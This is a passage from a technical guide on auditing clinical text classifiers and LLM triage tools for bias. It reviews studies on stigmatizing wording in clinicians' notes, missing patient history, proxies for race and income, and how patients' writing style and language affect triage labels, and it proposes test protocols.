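An auditor of a text classifier can run a similar check on patients whom staff neither tested nor escalated, by looking for emergency visits, admissions and deaths in the days after the message or visit. The search has to extend beyond the hospital's own records. Otherwise, when a patient goes home, gets worse and goes to a different hospital, the "non-urgent" label will look correct, and missed emergencies will be undercounted in groups that change hospitals or insurers more often.

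## Checking clinicians' notes for judgmental wording and missing information

Even with accurate labels, a classifier can make unequal errors if clinicians write differently about different groups of patients. A nurse who writes that a man "insists" his pain is severe suggests that she doubts him, while "reports" would be neutral. If nobody records a woman's heart failure, her shortness of breath looks less dangerous than it is. A note that mentions an interpreter or an ambulance contains a clue to the patient's language, race or income, even if the classifier isn't given that information directly. An auditor therefore has to check the notes for judgments, omissions and indirect clues before measuring how well the classifier sorts them.

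### Who receives judgmental wording

Researchers call wording in a patient's record "stigmatizing language" if it doubts, blames or belittles the patient. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on which wording is counted. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched a year of notes from New York City's public hospital system for nine openly negative terms, including "combative", "hysterical" and "difficult patient". At least one appeared in 93,107 of 15 million notes, or 0.6%. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites another large study that reported stigmatizing language in 42.8% to 59.1% of admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. Differences in note type can't plausibly explain such a wide gap, so the second study must have counted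 much milder wording.

In New York, 3.1% of all patients had at least one of the nine terms in their notes, compared with 15.9% of patients who had experienced homelessness and 15.3% of those with a substance or alcohol use disorder. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds were still 2.4 times as high for patients who had experienced homelessness and 3.1 times as high for those with a use disorder. The largest adjusted odds ratio, 10.1, was for patients with two or more chronic conditions. That ratio may partly reflect time spent in the hospital. The terms appeared in 1.0% of inpatient notes and 0.1% of outpatient notes, and the researchers adjusted for outpatient and emergency visits but not inpatient stays.

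Racial differences vary with the kind of wording. White patients in New York were slightly more likely than Black patients to have one of the nine terms in their notes (4.7% and 4.1%), and Hispanic patients were the least likely (2.1%). Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched 13 million notes for phrases that undermine a patient's credibility, such as "claims" and "insists", and found that clinicians were more likely to doubt the sincerity or competence of Black patients than of White patients (Medical Economics, *Study: Clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes*). The New York list contains none of these phrases, so an auditor who relied on it would miss this disparity.

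In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (2026), Xue, Chayko and Singh read 366 notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients at a Boston hospital, and 388 notes about other patients of broadly similar race, age and language. They found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the others. Part of the gap came from misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he", but the rate for gender-expansive patients was still 41.8% when misgendering was excluded.

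The design may exaggerate the difference. The researchers found gender-expansive patients by searching for words such as "transgender", which leaves out patients whose clinicians never mentioned their gender identity. The two people who coded the notes could usually see which group a patient belonged to. The analysis also did not adjust for diagnosis, although staff may describe patients' behavior more often during some admissions, such as psychiatric ones.

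Judgmental wording may also accompany worse care. In *Deadly Stigma*, Manasvini Singh (2026) compared hospital patients just above and just below the cutoff for obesity, who are classified differently but have similar health. Patients just above the cutoff received less diagnostic effort and were more likely to die in the hospital. The most stigmatizing clinicians also used more stigmatizing language about these patients. If this pattern is general, auditors will find fewer test results in the records that contain judgmental wording.

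### How judgmental wording changes a model's output

*People Talking and AI Listening* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with a model trained to predict death in intensive care. Specifying that a patient was Black lowered the predicted probability of death by 16%, while specifying that the patient was Caucasian had almost no effect. Removing stigmatizing language from the notes nearly eliminated this difference. Removing it from the training notes also narrowed the gap between Black and White patients in the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 2.97% to 0.05%. However, the list of 33 stigmatizing terms included "compliant", "adherent" and "narcotics". Removing these words also removes favorable and clinical information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stigma.

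Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested prompted LLMs in a more controlled way. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. For each note they also wrote 21 stigmatizing substitutions, seven each of doubt, blame and "maligning", meaning insulting or stereotyped descriptions. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. These examples come from the sickle cell note:

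| Type | Stigmatizing version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | "has been poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" (a preventive medicine) | "was unable to get his last hydroxyurea refill" |
| Maligning | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year", which typically require opioids |

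The team inserted one, four or seven phrases of a single type, or a random mix of up to 21. Each condition had 15 versions of the note, including the neutral one, and the team ran every version with 128 combinations of patient characteristics such as name, age, gender and race. They tested nine LLMs, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek that were current in early 2026, for a total of 69,120 queries. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum.

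For each note, a model had to choose one of four treatments. The least intensive scored 0, the two intermediate options 50 each, and the most intensive 100. For the sickle cell patient, the non-opioid painkiller ketorolac scored 0. Four milligrams of morphine or one milligram of hydromorphone, a stronger opioid, scored 50, and four milligrams of hydromorphone scored 100. If half of the answers moved from the top option to an intermediate one, the average score would fall by 25 points.

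All nine models shifted toward less intensive care. A single phrase produced a statistically significant shift, and more phrases produced a larger one. Huang and colleagues describe the size of the shift mainly by comparison, with the largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Qwen and DeepSeek shifted most and GLM least, and some models' choices remained fairly stable for some conditions. Doubt lowered the treatment scores more than blame or maligning did. The wording also had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race, so an audit that varied only those details would have missed most of the problem. Neither longer reasoning nor having the model rewrite the note first fully removed the effect.

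The models also filled in a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes toward a patient, and scores fell for every model and condition. This result matters less for triage, because one item is about how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and the word "noncompliant" in a note is an obvious reason to answer "likely".

The treatment results may not apply directly to a hospital. The experts invented all four notes, and 128 versions of one note do not represent 128 different patients. Statistical significance here means that a model responded consistently to that note, and another note about the same disease might produce a different shift. The scoring also assumes that more treatment is better. For example, a patient with knee pain had to receive both an MRI and a surgical referral for a score of 100, although a physician might reasonably continue with physical therapy first.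 The experiment tested treatment recommendations rather than triage levels, and it had no patient outcomes, so it cannot show that the lower-scoring choices would have harmed anyone.

Some substitutions changed the medical content as well as the tone. The neutral sickle cell note says the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while the other version says he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful physician might choose a lower opioid dose after reading the second version. This objection is weaker for wording that expresses doubt, because replacing "has" with "claims" or "insists" adds no medical fact. Such wording also had the largest effect on treatment. LLMs most likely do respond to the tone of a note, but the experiment probably overstates how much of the total shift comes from tone alone.

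The effect on inequality also depends on how often judgmental wording appears in each group's notes. Suppose a tool misses 10% of urgent patients whose notes are neutral and 30% of those whose notes contain judgmental phrases. If such phrases appear in 15% of one group's notes and 5% of another's, the tool will miss 13% of urgent patients in the first group and 11% in the second. The gap is only two percentage points, even though an urgent patient with a judgmental note is three times as likely to be missed. An auditor should therefore report errors for patients with and without such wording, as well as for the usual demographic groups.

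### Missing history

A classifier may fail to distinguish a note about a patient without heart disease from a note whose author never asked about it. Developers often ignore this difference. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 prediction tools built on health records did not account for missing data.

The amount of information missing from patients' records varies by group. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* reports that the availability and completeness of family history differed significantly by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language among 522,105 primary care patients. A tool that searches for a family history of cancer would miss patients whose clinicians never recorded their relatives' cancer.

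Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, measured how missing history affected an emergency triage tool. They used a version of TriageGO, which predicts a patient's risk of hospital admission, an emergency procedure and a critical outcome, then converts these risks into a recommended triage level. TriageGO uses coded fields, including the problem list, instead of free text. Clinicians record a patient's medical conditions in the problem list. For 61,782 emergency department visits at Johns Hopkins Hospital, they compared the model's predictions using the list as it stood at triage with those using the fuller list at the end of the visit or hospital stay.

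| | Black patients | Non-Hispanic White patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits with an empty problem list at triage | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| Visits with an empty problem list at the end | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| Admissions missed, using the triage list | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| Admissions missed, using the fuller list | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| False alarms for admission, using the triage list | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| False alarms for admission, using the fuller list | 22.6% | 31.6% |

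The fuller list modestly improved the model's ranking of patients, by similar amounts in both groups. Its c-statistic, the probability that it ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, rose by 0.03 to 0.06. When changes differed between groups, most were slightly larger for White patients. For example, false alarms for admission rose by 5.2 percentage points among White patients and 2.8 among Black patients. The researchers concluded that problems missing from the original list probably did not cause large racial disparities in this model.

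Missed admissions fell by 14 points for Black patients and 16 for White patients, which looks much more important than the change in ranking, though the true fall may be smaller. Clinicians add diagnoses during a hospital stay, so an admitted patient's list grows partly because of the admission the model is supposed to predict. The results held when the researchers left out updates for sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that often develop in the hospital, but other diagnoses could cause the same problem.

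The experiment may have underestimated how much history was missing for Black patients, because it could restore only what somebody eventually wrote down. Black patients were more likely to leave before a clinician saw them (15.1% compared with 12.6%) and more likely to go home from the emergency department (61.9% compared with 51.6%), so clinicians had less opportunity to complete their lists. The experiment's finding of small racial differences applies to one tool at one hospital, and free-text notes may have different gaps.

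Adding indicators for missing values to a model does not necessarily reduce disparities between patient groups. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (2023), a dissertation, tested several ways of handling missing data in a palliative care model, and none eliminated the existing disparities. Adding an indicator for each missing value produced the largest disparities and would have directed more palliative care to White patients.

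### Details that reveal a patient's group

Deleting explicit mentions of race from a note does not remove all information about the patient's race. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, trained models to identify patients' race from nurses' notes at a Boston and a New York hospital after deleting words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". Given one Black and one White patient, the best model correctly picked which was Black 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. Forty-two physicians could not accurately identify patients' race from the same redacted notes, so an auditor cannot rely on reading a note to decide whether it still contains clues to race.

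Some of the clues were medical conditions, such as sickle cell anemia and diabetes, that are more common among Black patients. Others raised concerns about care. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should note these signs in everyone. If nurses overlook paleness on darker skin, its absence from a note is both a clue to race and missing clinical information, and a triage classifier that treats paleness as a warning sign will miss more Black patients. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues showed that models trained on the redacted notes could still reproduce biased treatment decisions.

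General-purpose LLMs can pick up similar signals. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identifies internal features of two small Google LLMs, both Gemma 2 models, that predict a patient's race from hospital notes. But a model that can infer race does not necessarily use it to set a triage level.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) directly tested how such details affect triage levels. GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, assigned ESI levels to 220 emergency visits at the Boston hospital. It rated each visit first without an added detail, and then with a favorable or unfavorable sentence about one of 32 possible proxies for a patient's background. For insurance, for example, the sentence described either a patient with comprehensive private coverage or an uninsured patient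 who had delayed care because of the cost.

For about three quarters of the proxies, the average ESI level differed significantly between the favorable and unfavorable versions. With 32 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two such results on average. Some proxies moved the level in the same direction whether the sentence was favorable or unfavorable, which suggests that the model was reacting to the topic rather than to what the sentence said about the patient.

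Ambulance arrival is a proxy that could create a racial gap. Arriving by ambulance raised the model's severity rating, and in the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. Together, these patterns would tend to make the model rate White patients as more urgent. Zhang demonstrated each pattern separately but did not measure any resulting racial gap.

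Some shifts in the experiment were not mistakes, because several sentences contained information that a triage nurse might reasonably use, such as a hospital discharge within the past two weeks or fear of a violent partner. The transport pair changed two things at once, because the patient who came by car had also recognized the symptoms promptly. Ambulance arrival can be a useful predictor, and TriageGO includes it. An auditor who finds that a proxy changes the output should check whether the proxy predicts urgent illness equally well in each group before recommending its removal. Newer models may respond differently, so each hospital needs to test the version it plans to use.

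### A procedure for auditing the notes

The audit should use exactly the text the classifier will receive, including any older notes, and nothing staff wrote after the triage decision. It should compare groups within the same type of note. In New York, social workers, counselors and psychologists used the nine terms in 1.7% of their notes, while every other type of staff used them in less than 1%. A group that sees more social workers would therefore appear to receive harsher wording even if each profession wrote about all groups in the same way.

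1. Count the words in each note and compare the groups' medians, both overall and among patients whom the reference standard identifies as urgent. Very sick patients may have longer notes, which could hide a gap in the overall figures.
2. Count missing information, such as an empty problem list or no record of medicines, pain score or when symptoms began. Record "not asked" separately from "asked and absent" wherever the notes allow it.
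3. Count flagged phrases, with separate totals for doubt, blame and maligning. Clinicians should then read a sample from each group, because context matters. "Combative" may describe a symptom of a head injury, and a "difficult stick" is a patient whose veins are hard to reach with a needle.
4. Run the classifier on pairs of notes that differ only in wording, and count how often the label changes and in which direction.

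Software can speed up the third step, but its errors may suggest a disparity that does not exist. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 notes. The most accurate setup caught 94.1% of stigmatizing notes but also flagged 52.6% of the neutral ones. At those rates, if 5% of a hospital's notes were stigmatizing, only about 9% of the flagged notes would be. False flags were most common in long notes about complicated illnesses, so a group with sicker patients could wrongly appear to receive more judgmental wording.

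Xue and colleagues tested a detector whose false positive rates differed by 15.8 percentage points between notes about gender-expansive patients and other notes. To illustrate the effect of a similar gap, suppose 10% of the notes in each of two groups are stigmatizing and a detector catches 90% of them in both groups. If its false positive rates are 10% and 25%, it will flag 18% of one group's notes and 31.5% of the other's. The auditor can correct for this by having people check flagged and unflagged notes from each group and estimating the detector's error rates for each group separately.

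For the fourth step, clinicians can rewrite flagged notes in neutral language and insert judgmental phrases into neutral notes from every group. A second clinician should confirm that both versions contain the same medical facts. Clinicians should also make control pairs by replacing one neutral wording with another, because rewriting alone can change a model's predictions, as it may have done in the Bordeaux experiment. A shift is evidence that judgmental wording matters only if it is larger than the shift in these control pairs. The auditor can test omissions and indirect clues the same way, by deleting a condition from a complete history or changing how the patient arrived, then running the note again.

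Inserting phrases also helps when real examples are scarce. At the New York rate of 0.9% for emergency notes, a sample of 10,000 notes would contain only about 90 with one of the nine terms, too few to compare most groups.

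## Checking patients' messages for effects of style and language

Patients write portal messages in their own words. They may misspell a symptom, mention it after two sentences of apology, or write in Spanish. Mitchell Tang and colleagues found that staff at Mass General Brigham responded to such differences, and a classifier may do the same. An auditor needs to check whether patients with the same medical need get the same label when they write differently.

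### Unfamiliar wording and missing information

Three patients with the same kind of heart attack might write:

- "Since this morning I've had crushing chest pain that spreads to my left arm."
- "my chest feel like somebody sitting on it since i woke up an it go down my left arm"
- "chest hurts again, can someone call"

The second message contains every detail that makes the first one urgent, so if a classifier rates it as less urgent, the wording has caused an error. The third leaves out the pressure, the arm and the time of onset. A low score may be reasonable given that text, although the patient is in just as much danger.

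LLMs can interpret much informal language. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) explains that they have learned many everyday terms for symptoms from forums and question-and-answer sites. They are more likely to misread regional and dialect expressions. In parts of the southern United States, "fell out" can mean "fainted", but a model may think the patient fell. In African American English, "I been had this pain" means that the pain began long ago, but a model may treat the pain as new. In either case, the model would base its label on a wrong fact.

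The two causes need different remedies. A hospital can reduce misreading with a better model, instruction or set of training examples. If the message lacks information, someone has to ask the patient for it. Clinicians' two-stage review, first of the message alone and then with the full record, can tell the causes apart. In this example with invented numbers, the tool flags only messages that clinicians also consider urgent:

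| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Urgent patients, judged from the full record | 100 | 100 |
| Urgent patients whom clinicians recognize from the message alone | 92 | 80 |
| Urgent patients whom the tool flags | 83 | 60 |
| Misses where the message lacked information | 8 | 20 |
| Misses where the message was clear enough | 9 | 20 |

The tool misses 17 urgent patients in group A and 40 in group B. A model that read messages as accurately as the clinicians do would still miss 8 and 20, so better software alone would close only about half of the gap.

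### Thirteen tools on messages from Medicaid patients

Basu and colleagues tested thirteen tools on 2,000 text messages sent by 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio between January 2023 and November 2025. The patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The researchers left out messages that were only about appointments, bills or refills. About 42% of the patients were Black, 42% White and 4% Hispanic, and two thirds were female. Parents or guardians wrote for the 8% who were children.

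Three physicians reviewed each message without seeing the tools' output or, at first, each other's answers. They recorded whether it contained a hazard, such as an obstetric, cardiac or mental health one, and what action it called for. The majority answer became the reference standard, and a senior physician settled the remaining disagreements. Chance-corrected agreement on whether a hazard was present was high, at 0.82. The physicians found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%).

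Six of the setups used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an instruction to put safety first and lean toward escalation. In three of these, the model also received eight similar messages with their correct labels. The other tools, except for a set of keyword rules, learned from 570 labeled messages sent to the same service.

| Tool | Hazards caught (sensitivity) | Harmless messages flagged |
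|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| Reinforcement-learning controller, tuned for reward | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| Action recommender | 42.4% | 19.8% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) on sentence meaning | 42.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with similar examples | 26.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with similar examples | 21.8% | 8.2% |
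| Classifier of hazard types | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Keyword rules | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement-learning controller, tuned for sensitivity | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with similar examples | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The two tools that caught nearly every hazard also flagged nine out of ten harmless messages. GPT-5.5, the best of the LLMs, missed 112 of the 165 hazards. The controller tuned for sensitivity caught only four hazards, which shows that a threshold chosen on one set of messages can fail badly on another.

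The LLMs did much better on 41 scenarios written by physicians than on the real messages. GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of the hazards in those scenarios and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5%. Adding similar examples raised both to 100% but lowered their sensitivity on the real messages. A hospital that tested these models only on invented cases would have badly overestimated their safety.

The real messages had a lower reading level than the scripted ones (grade 4.6 vs. 5.8), and more of them contained colloquial language (59.1% vs. 19.5%). However, they had fewer abbreviations (24.5% vs. 36.6%) and fewer references that the reader had to infer (7.8% vs. 29.3%). The list of colloquial terms included some that the researchers had collected from this messaging service, so it was bound to match more of the real messages.

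These differences do not show that wording caused the misses. The scripted scenarios described different cases from the patients' messages. They were chosen as typical presentations, and two thirds of them were hazards. The tools trained on the service's own messages also did poorly, although their training data included its patients' style of writing. XGBoost ranked a hazard above a harmless message only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The small training set may explain this. If the physicians worked from the message text alone, missing information is probably not the main cause, because they recognized the hazards and mostly agreed on them. Testing the same cases in both styles would have separated the effects of wording and content.

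The study gives limited evidence about differences between patient groups. Basu and colleagues analyzed sensitivity by sex and race, but if hazards were equally common in every group, only about six of the hazards would come from Hispanic patients. The patients were unusual even among people with Medicaid, with about four times the national rate of emergency visits. Newer models have since replaced all three LLMs and might do better on the same messages.

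### The same message in a different style

To isolate the effect of style, researchers have to give a model several versions of the same case. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues did this in *The Medium is the Message* (2025) with 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each case. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, two made the language "uncertain" or "colorful" (more dramatic), and five changed only the typing, for example by adding typos or extra spaces.

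The four models were GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. From each answer, the researchers extracted whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or receive a resource such as a test. Because an LLM can change its answer even when the message stays the same, they subtracted the changes that occurred when they simply asked again. These are the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

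| Alteration | Any change in advice | Change toward less care | Wrong change toward less care |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
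| All uppercase | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases with a clinician's answer. Advice about seeing a clinician changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. Overall accuracy did not fall, even though more patients were wrongly told to stay at home.

The alterations did more harm to women. With most alterations, women were more likely than men to receive changed advice about seeing a clinician, and more likely to wrongly lose a recommendation to see one. When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women. Advice about managing at home sometimes changed more often for men, but wrong changes toward staying at home were still more common for women. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed gender from the text and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed.

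The comparison between women and men is weaker than the comparison between versions, because the women and men had different complaints. Perhaps more of the women's cases were close to the line between staying at home and seeing a clinician, where a small change to the message can alter the answer. The clinicians' answers covered about 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions, so few cases of each gender remained.

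The rewriting may also have changed some medical content. Llama-3-8B, a small model, produced the colorful versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. A more dramatic description of pain can reasonably suggest more severe pain. Typos and extra spaces don't change the medical content, but they poorly imitate the writing of patients with limited English, whom the researchers wanted to represent. People writing in a second language choose different words and may leave out details they cannot express.

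All four models are now out of date. A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Qwen2.5-32B and MedGemma-27B, and compared them with ten physicians. These models are newer, but none was among the leading models of 2026. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colorful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9. MedGemma was the least accurate on the original cases, but no alteration lowered its accuracy by more than 3.6 points.

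The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across the alterations, Qwen's by 13.0 and DeepSeek's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, which was almost inevitable because the cases were chosen for their stable recommendations. The selection is more useful as a check that the rewriting had not obviously changed the case, although the researchers acknowledge that a yes-or-no recommendation can stay the same when a detail has changed.

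The two studies found harm in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, altered messages led to more wrong advice to stay at home. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered messages often made this worse. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its own model will err towards too much care rather than too little.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 60 low-risk health questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models in English and Chinese, varying the formality and apparent health literacy of the wording. All five models gave slightly less complete answers to formal English questions with low-literacy wording, by 0.08 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The questions excluded emergencies, so the study did not test whether the models would miss one.

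*BayesBench* (2026) tested models on patients who exaggerate or downplay their symptoms. The models could often recognize the patient's style, but they did not reliably adjust their urgency ratings for it. Patients who downplay symptoms are the greater concern for triage, because an uncorrected rating would delay their care.

### What the public test sets contain

A hospital without labeled messages may use a public test set. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* introduced one with 1,569 messages: 1,121 from Reddit, 388 from a large regional US hospital and 60 that experts wrote. The hospital messages are not public. For the Reddit and hospital messages, an LLM inferred the urgency from a clinician's reply. For example, a message went into the most urgent of six levels if the reply sent the patient to an emergency department.

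Labels made this way carry over any mistake in the clinician's reply. The researchers also removed messages with unclear replies, and pairs in which an LLM could not tell from the replies which patient was more urgent. This makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes many vague messages, which are the most likely to lack information. The models were instructed to judge urgency by medical content and not by how anxious the patient sounded.

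The paper reports errors by gender and age, but not by language or dialect. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, correctly identified the more urgent patient in 63.8% of pairs when the less urgent patient was a woman, but in only 32.4% when that patient was a man. It apparently tended to rate men as more urgent. However, the 435 pairs came from only 30 expert-written messages and, judging from the counts, just five of these were from men, so one or two unusual messages could have produced the whole difference.

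For *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test set of 300 questions from a public medical website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the labels, and two researchers reviewed them and changed 38%. No clinician checked the final labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, given twelve worked examples, identified 17 of the 26 emergencies in the set (65%, 95% confidence interval 46% to 85%). With so few emergencies, separate estimates for each patient group would be almost useless.

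Zhou and Li also excluded messages with fewer than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a message such as "chest hurts again, can someone call" could not appear in their test. They name non-English communication as another gap.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested eleven models on triage advice for patients. In the 232 cases where the patient was the speaker, the models overrated the urgency in 29.4% and underrated it in 11.3%. The benchmark also reports results by medical specialty, although some of these groups are small. An auditor checking for errors that affect a hospital's Spanish-speaking patients needs results broken down by language and writing style.

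A hospital's own portal messages can leave out the patients an audit most needs to include. *Language Barriers and Access to Hospital Patient Portals in the US* found that 150 of 511 hospitals (29.4%) had portals in English only. Another 59.7% offered only English and Spanish, and only 4.7% offered the most common other language in their county.

### Messages in other languages

Most of the recent evidence on non-English triage comes from India. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to a maternal health organization in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Many people type Nepali and the Indian languages in the Latin alphabet, and about four fifths of the Hindi messages were written this way. Trained annotators used rules developed with medical experts to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to decide.

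These are the average results for true emergencies across four of the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model's label for a true emergency | English | Other languages, native script | Other languages, Latin alphabet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |

The models recognized emergencies at similar rates in all three columns, but the columns differed in how the models labeled the emergencies they missed. If staff promptly read every message labeled "insufficient information", patients who described emergencies in the Latin alphabet would be safer than those who used native script, because the models dismiss fewer of their messages as non-emergencies. If that label sends a message to the ordinary queue, patients who used the Latin alphabet would be slightly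 worse off. An auditor therefore has to check what the hospital does with each label before counting it as a miss.

People who use different scripts may also write about different problems. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 existing health questions into both scripts. The script itself still affected performance, with the models' F1 scores averaging 5.4 points lower on the Latin-alphabet versions.

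Khullar and colleagues also tried to separate misreading from poor judgment. They had GPT-5.1 assess the reasoning that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, wrote while labeling messages written in the Latin alphabet. GPT-5.1 attributed 81% of the Kannada errors and 74% of the Telugu errors to misunderstanding the message, but only 27% of the Hindi errors. In most of the Hindi errors, Qwen3-32B apparently understood the message but still chose the wrong label. These percentages are rough because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

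Translating messages into English before triage improved results for messages in the Latin alphabet but worsened them for messages in native script. On Latin-alphabet messages, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 75.9% to 78.9% and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5% to 77.1%. In another test, GPT-4o converted every message to cleaned-up native script and reasoned step by step before labeling it. Its F1 score for Latin-alphabet messages rose to 77.7%, but the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. A hospital that compared only F1 scores could therefore adopt a conversion step that misses more emergencies.

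A model can also interpret a message correctly and still use its language to infer where the patient lives. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a persistent headache with blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended an emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but never in Japanese or Hindi, although it rated the severity almost equally in all six languages. When Wong translated the Japanese version back into English, the rate was again about the same as for the original English, so a faulty translation was not the cause.

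Location had a large effect. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the emergency room rate by up to 76.7 percentage points for the non-English messages. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered that patient's rate from 30% to 6.7%. The experiment used one set of symptoms and 30 runs per version, so the exact rates may not apply to other cases. A hospital can check for the problem by stating its location in the model's instructions and running the test again.

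Smaller gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, escalated 91.1% of the cases that needed it in English, 88.9% in Hindi and 85.6% in Assamese. Each language had 90 such cases, so the gap between English and Assamese is five cases. The assistant escalated all 45 immediate emergencies in English, but missed one in Hindi and three in Assamese. This pattern justifies a larger test but does not establish a difference between languages.

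Auditors need to separately test messages that mix languages. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a MedGemma-based triage chatbot for a respiratory screening program in India. The chatbot routed every English conversation correctly but handled Hindi and mixed Hindi-English conversations poorly.

Some studies of medical translation do not test the direction that triage requires. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) tested translating medical information for patients from English into eight languages. A triage tool has to translate patients' messages into English, and those messages are informal and sometimes misspelled. Success with edited hospital leaflets is weak evidence that a tool can translate such messages accurately.

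Speech recognition creates a similar risk for patients who dictate messages or leave voicemails. If the software drops the "not" from "I can not feel my leg", the transcript reverses the symptom. None of these studies measured how often transcription errors change a triage label, or whether this happens more often for patients with certain accents. A hospital that accepts dictated messages has to measure this with its own recordings.

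### A test protocol for style and language

The hospital's own messages are the best starting material, supplemented with extra urgent messages because only urgent messages can be missed. The sample should include very short messages and any that the tool normally excludes.

1. Rewrite each message in another style, changing one feature at a time, such as spelling, tone, dialect or language. People who write that way themselves should do the rewriting. They should work in both directions, turning informal messages into standard English as well as the reverse.
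2. Ask clinicians to confirm that the two versions are medically equivalent. Each clinician should see only one version of a case, list its symptoms, their onset and severity, and assign an urgency level. Keep the pair only if both the facts and the urgency match.
3. Test missing information separately. Delete one fact at a time from a complete message, and have clinicians judge whether the shorter version still calls for urgent care or at least a phone call.
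4. Run every version through the complete system, including translation and the rules that act on the label. Repeat each run, because an LLM's answer can change by chance.
5. Count the urgent cases that the tool catches in one version and misses in the other.

Suppose clinicians confirm 200 urgent pairs, each with a standard English version and an informal one, and the tool gives these results:

| | Informal version caught | Informal version missed |
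|---|---:|---:|
| Standard version caught | 150 | 24 |
| Standard version missed | 6 | 20 |

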